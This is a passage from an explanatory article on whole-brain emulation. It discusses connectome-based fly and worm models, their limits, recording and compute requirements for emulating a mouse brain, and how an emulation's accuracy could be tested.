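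The model of the sense of smell had larger errors. In a live fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, but in the model it activated 68 percent, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The team had to cut one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength to get a realistic response.

The team also put the network in a simulated body and had it search for odours among obstacles. It reached 95 percent of the sources, compared with 18 percent for the network with shuffled partners. But a hand-written rule, not the network, computed the turns. The rule compared the odour on the left and right and multiplied the difference by a number from the mushroom body that expressed how attractive the odour was. When the researchers removed the mushroom body and fixed that number at a constant, the simulated fly still reached every source in a test arena. The experiment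 therefore shows that the real wiring carries a useful "approach" signal and that shuffled wiring mostly doesn't, but it is much weaker evidence that the wiring can steer a fly.

### Eon Systems' fly and the flies that play games

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company that wants to emulate human brains, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* quotes the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, as writing "We've uploaded a fruit fly". A few days after the video, the company published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

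According to that account, the team, which includes Philip Shiu, combined existing models. Virtual sugar and dust activated taste and touch neurons in Shiu's brain model. The team used the activity of a few output neurons to drive a published model of the fly's body. One pair of neuron types controlled turning, another type set forward speed, and MN9 triggered feeding. The brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds.

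The leg movements came from controllers that researchers had trained to imitate real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affected the body. It also fed in signals from Lappalainen's vision model, but calls these "decorative" because they hardly affected what the simulated fly did. The demonstration used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its nerve cord.

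The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body model with built-in walking can turn almost any signal into plausible behaviour. Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed how serious this problem is in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a worm's connectome to a fly's body and training a network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the model walked very much like a fly.

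Eon's fly is a better case than that, because experiments had already supported the pathways from sugar to feeding and from touch to grooming. But the account gives no results for a brain with shuffled wiring in the same body, so we can't tell how much the wiring contributed to the fly's overall behaviour. Eon itself writes that the results don't prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

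The publication of the male fly map in September 2026 led to a wave of hobby projects. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that engineers had used the map to run the video games Doom and Super Mario 64. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind several such projects and found that most did not complete the loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of a fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had learned one track and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Mineault writes that the connectome is irrelevant in other projects, which trained a flexible program on top of it or changed its connection strengths by training.

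*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a project that includes feedback. A webcam drives the simulated visual neurons, the leg motor neurons steer a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors drive the fly's sense of balance. According to the same page, the Doom and Mario projects have no such feedback.

| Model | What the wiring supplied | What people added or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | Whether an odour attracts the fly; activity of the leg motor neurons | Turning rule and gait |
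| Eon Systems | Routes from taste and touch to a few output neurons | Trained walking; hand-set links between brain and body |
| Beat Saber fly | Unclear, probably little | Training on one track |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy* | Routes from visual and balance neurons to motor neurons | Conversion of camera images to nerve signals, and of motor signals to speed |
| Tuthill and colleagues | Nothing about flies | Trained network that moves the legs |

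Researchers can also use a connectome as the layout of a network and train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a walking controller of this type. Such a controller may learn faster or walk better than others, but that wouldn't show that a fly's brain works the same way.

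### The worm after forty years

The strongest evidence against relying on wiring is that nobody has produced a convincing emulation of *C. elegans*, four decades after researchers mapped its 302 neurons.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project started in 2011, built a detailed simulation of the worm's body and nervous system that can do basic crawling. Its simulated neurons move the body but get no sensory feedback from it. BAAIWorm (2024), the most advanced later model, adds that feedback. It includes 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and it zigzags towards food. But its makers could check their single-cell models against electrical recordings from only five neurons, and they adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole worm.

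In one experiment comparing the worm's wiring with the flow of signals, researchers stimulated neurons in its head one at a time with light and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals often travelled differently than expected from the anatomy, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors in the worm, but no simulation yet includes them. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections, so even a perfect map of one worm may not fit recordings from another.

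The worm may be an unusually hard case for its size. Few of its neurons seem to fire spikes, and it relies heavily on signals outside synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues also blame immature recording methods and the lack of a well-funded team with all the necessary skills. The worm's history shows that a complete map isn't enough, but not which of the missing measurements matters most.

### Why many settings fit the same recordings

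A modeller can try to estimate the unknown values by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings from an animal, but usually many different settings match equally well.

Suppose neuron A excites B, B excites C, and C's response depends on the product of the two connection strengths. If a researcher records only A and C and finds a product of 6, the strengths could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. Recording B as well helps, but an unseen neuron D could be driving both A and B, making their activity rise and fall together even if A had no effect on B. Recording for longer would confirm this correlation without showing what causes it.

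If researchers activate A at random times and B responds, D can't be the explanation. They can activate A using optogenetics, which involves giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein and switching them on or off with light.

Lappalainen's 50 trained models illustrate the problem in a real circuit. They had the same wiring and performed the task about equally well, but their parameters differed. The team treated a prediction as more reliable when the models agreed on it.

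A connectome reduces the number of experiments needed to map how strongly each neuron affects the others (the "effectome"). A fly brain has far too many pairs of neurons to test them all, so *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil et al., 2024) proposes using the connectome to choose which neurons to stimulate. Only about 0.01 percent of the pairs share a synapse, which leaves about two million to test. This reduction depends on unconnected neurons having little direct effect on each other, and evidence from the worm suggests that this may not hold where neuropeptides matter.

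Fitting a model to recordings without a wiring map takes a great deal of data. One team trained networks on the activity of 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the team would need recordings from about 8,400 worms to predict nine times as far ahead.

### How much of a brain researchers can record

The largest recordings in mice cover about one million neurons in the cortex at once, a little over 1 percent of the brain's neurons. They use calcium imaging, in which a protein glows when calcium enters an active neuron. The glow changes slowly, so the method misses individual spikes in many cell types. Electrodes detect every spike to within a millisecond, but only in a few thousand neurons. Newer proteins that respond to voltage can show fast activity in tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish, though only for short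 periods.

Living tissue scatters light, and stronger light heats and damages it. Kording and colleagues report that the scale of electrical recordings doubles about every seven years. If imaging grew at that rate, going from one million mouse neurons to all 70 million would take about 43 years. Progress could be faster. Zanichelli and colleagues name 100 million neurons as a challenge for the coming decade, but warn that physical limits may stop progress before it reaches that number.

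One proposal is to learn first how structure relates to function in small animals. Researchers would record and stimulate the neurons of a worm, fish or fly, then map the wiring and molecules of the same individual. A program trained on these paired recordings and maps could learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Modellers could then apply it to a mouse brain whose activity nobody had fully recorded. A team at Janelia took a step towards this by recording a zebrafish's neural activity before mapping its brain.

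Kording and colleagues want to train such a program on single synapses and cells, so that they would not have to record whole brains. Researchers would stimulate a piece of tissue, measure how its synapses and neurons respond, and then image the same tissue with molecular labels. The program would return a range of likely values for each synapse instead of a single number. The team thinks training would require examples from hundreds of synapse classes, each under several conditions, and knows of no existing dataset that would be adequate.

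They suggest testing the method on the retina first, because researchers can control exactly what light enters it and record the spikes that come out. If the method fails there, they write, the whole programme fails. Even if it works in the retina, it could fail elsewhere. Preserving the tissue may destroy chemical details that affect a synapse's strength, and rules learned in a fish or fly may not hold in a mouse. Nobody yet knows how small errors in billions of synapses would add up.

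### The computer needed to run a mouse brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of one mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A model of 70 million neurons would therefore need roughly 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 operations per second) and 1 to 2 terabytes. One current high-end graphics processor can do the arithmetic, but the largest, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven of them.

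Most of the memory holds synapses. If a mouse brain has 500 billion synapses, 1 to 2 terabytes allows only 2 to 4 bytes for each. Whenever a neuron fires, the computer has to find the thousands of neurons that neuron connects to and add a small number to the input of each. At an average of one spike per neuron per second, this would take 500 billion additions per second, only 0.5 percent of the 0.1 petaFLOP/s. Fetching the data is the slow part, because the receiving neurons are scattered across memory.

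Dividing the model between processors also slows it down, because neurons on one processor connect to neurons on the others. With the 1.8-millisecond synaptic delay in Shiu's model, the processors would have to exchange spikes at least 550 times per second of simulated time. For the model to run in real time, each exchange would have to finish before the next was due. If the processors spent their time waiting for these exchanges, faster arithmetic wouldn't speed up the simulation.

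A model of the fly brain is already easy to run. *Fly Rig Anatomy* simulates all 166,700 neurons of the male map on one consumer graphics card at 1.46 times real speed, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes fitting the same map onto a single reprogrammable chip.

These figures assume very simple neurons. They will be much higher if an emulation has to include each neuron's branches, ion channels and changing synapses. A 2025 simulation with more detailed neurons covered 9 million cells of mouse cortex and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Fitting a model also takes more computation than running it, since a team may have to run it thousands of times to find good parameters. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* describes the difficulty of exploring parameters as a major drawback of very large simulations.

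### How to tell whether an emulation works

Lifelike movement isn't sufficient evidence that an emulation is accurate, because Tuthill's fly moved that way with a worm's wiring. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that an emulation's neurons should fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task. It asks, for instance, whether a digital fly's internal compass behaves like a real fly's.

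Kording and colleagues propose tests at three levels, with the criteria published in advance. For a synapse, the model should predict the size and timing of the response, including under a drug it was not trained on. For a cell, it should predict how firing changes with input. For a circuit, it should predict how activity changes when researchers stimulate or silence some of the neurons. Predicting the effects of new interventions is a harder test than predicting ordinary activity, because a model with wrong connections can still learn the usual patterns.

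Each test also needs a control, such as Minnick's shuffled network, which had the same body, rules and inputs as the real one and differed only in each neuron's partners. Without that comparison, we could learn little about the wiring from the 95 percent success rate.

Emulating a particular animal requires more. The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether the model has that individual's memories. One could train two mice to expect food after different sounds, map and emulate both brains, and see whether each emulation responded to the sound its mouse had learned. Because mapping destroys the brain, researchers would have to record everything they wanted to compare while the mice were alive.

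### Whether wiring or function is the harder half

Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, expects that scientists will soon know far more about the structure of nervous systems than about their activity, and that many investigations will start from the wiring. He used the fly's wiring map to predict that six cell types in the visual system help the fly detect the orientation of shapes. On this view, the map is the hard and valuable part, since researchers can use it to choose their experiments. The fly results partly support this view. Shiu's model needed only one number to be adjusted, and shuffling the connections ruined both that model's response to sugar and the navigation of Minnick's fly.

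Kording and colleagues take the opposite view and call shared calibration data the bottleneck. Their co-authors include connectomics researchers such as Michał Januszewski, who helped build flood-filling networks and PATHFINDER, and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio. They expect the maps to be made but worry that nobody will be able to run them as models.

Whether wiring or function is harder to work out depends partly on the animal. For the worm and the fly, function is clearly harder, because researchers have the wiring and still can't reproduce most of the behaviour. Mineault adds that wiring explains more in a fly, whose brain varies little between individuals, than in the mammalian cortex, where learning shapes more of the function. A mouse map would therefore probably leave more to explain than the fly maps did. The map would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but the steps are known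 and teams can estimate their cost. Nobody can yet estimate the cost of measuring or inferring the function of the mouse's 70 million neurons, because no one has shown a method that works even for the worm's 302.
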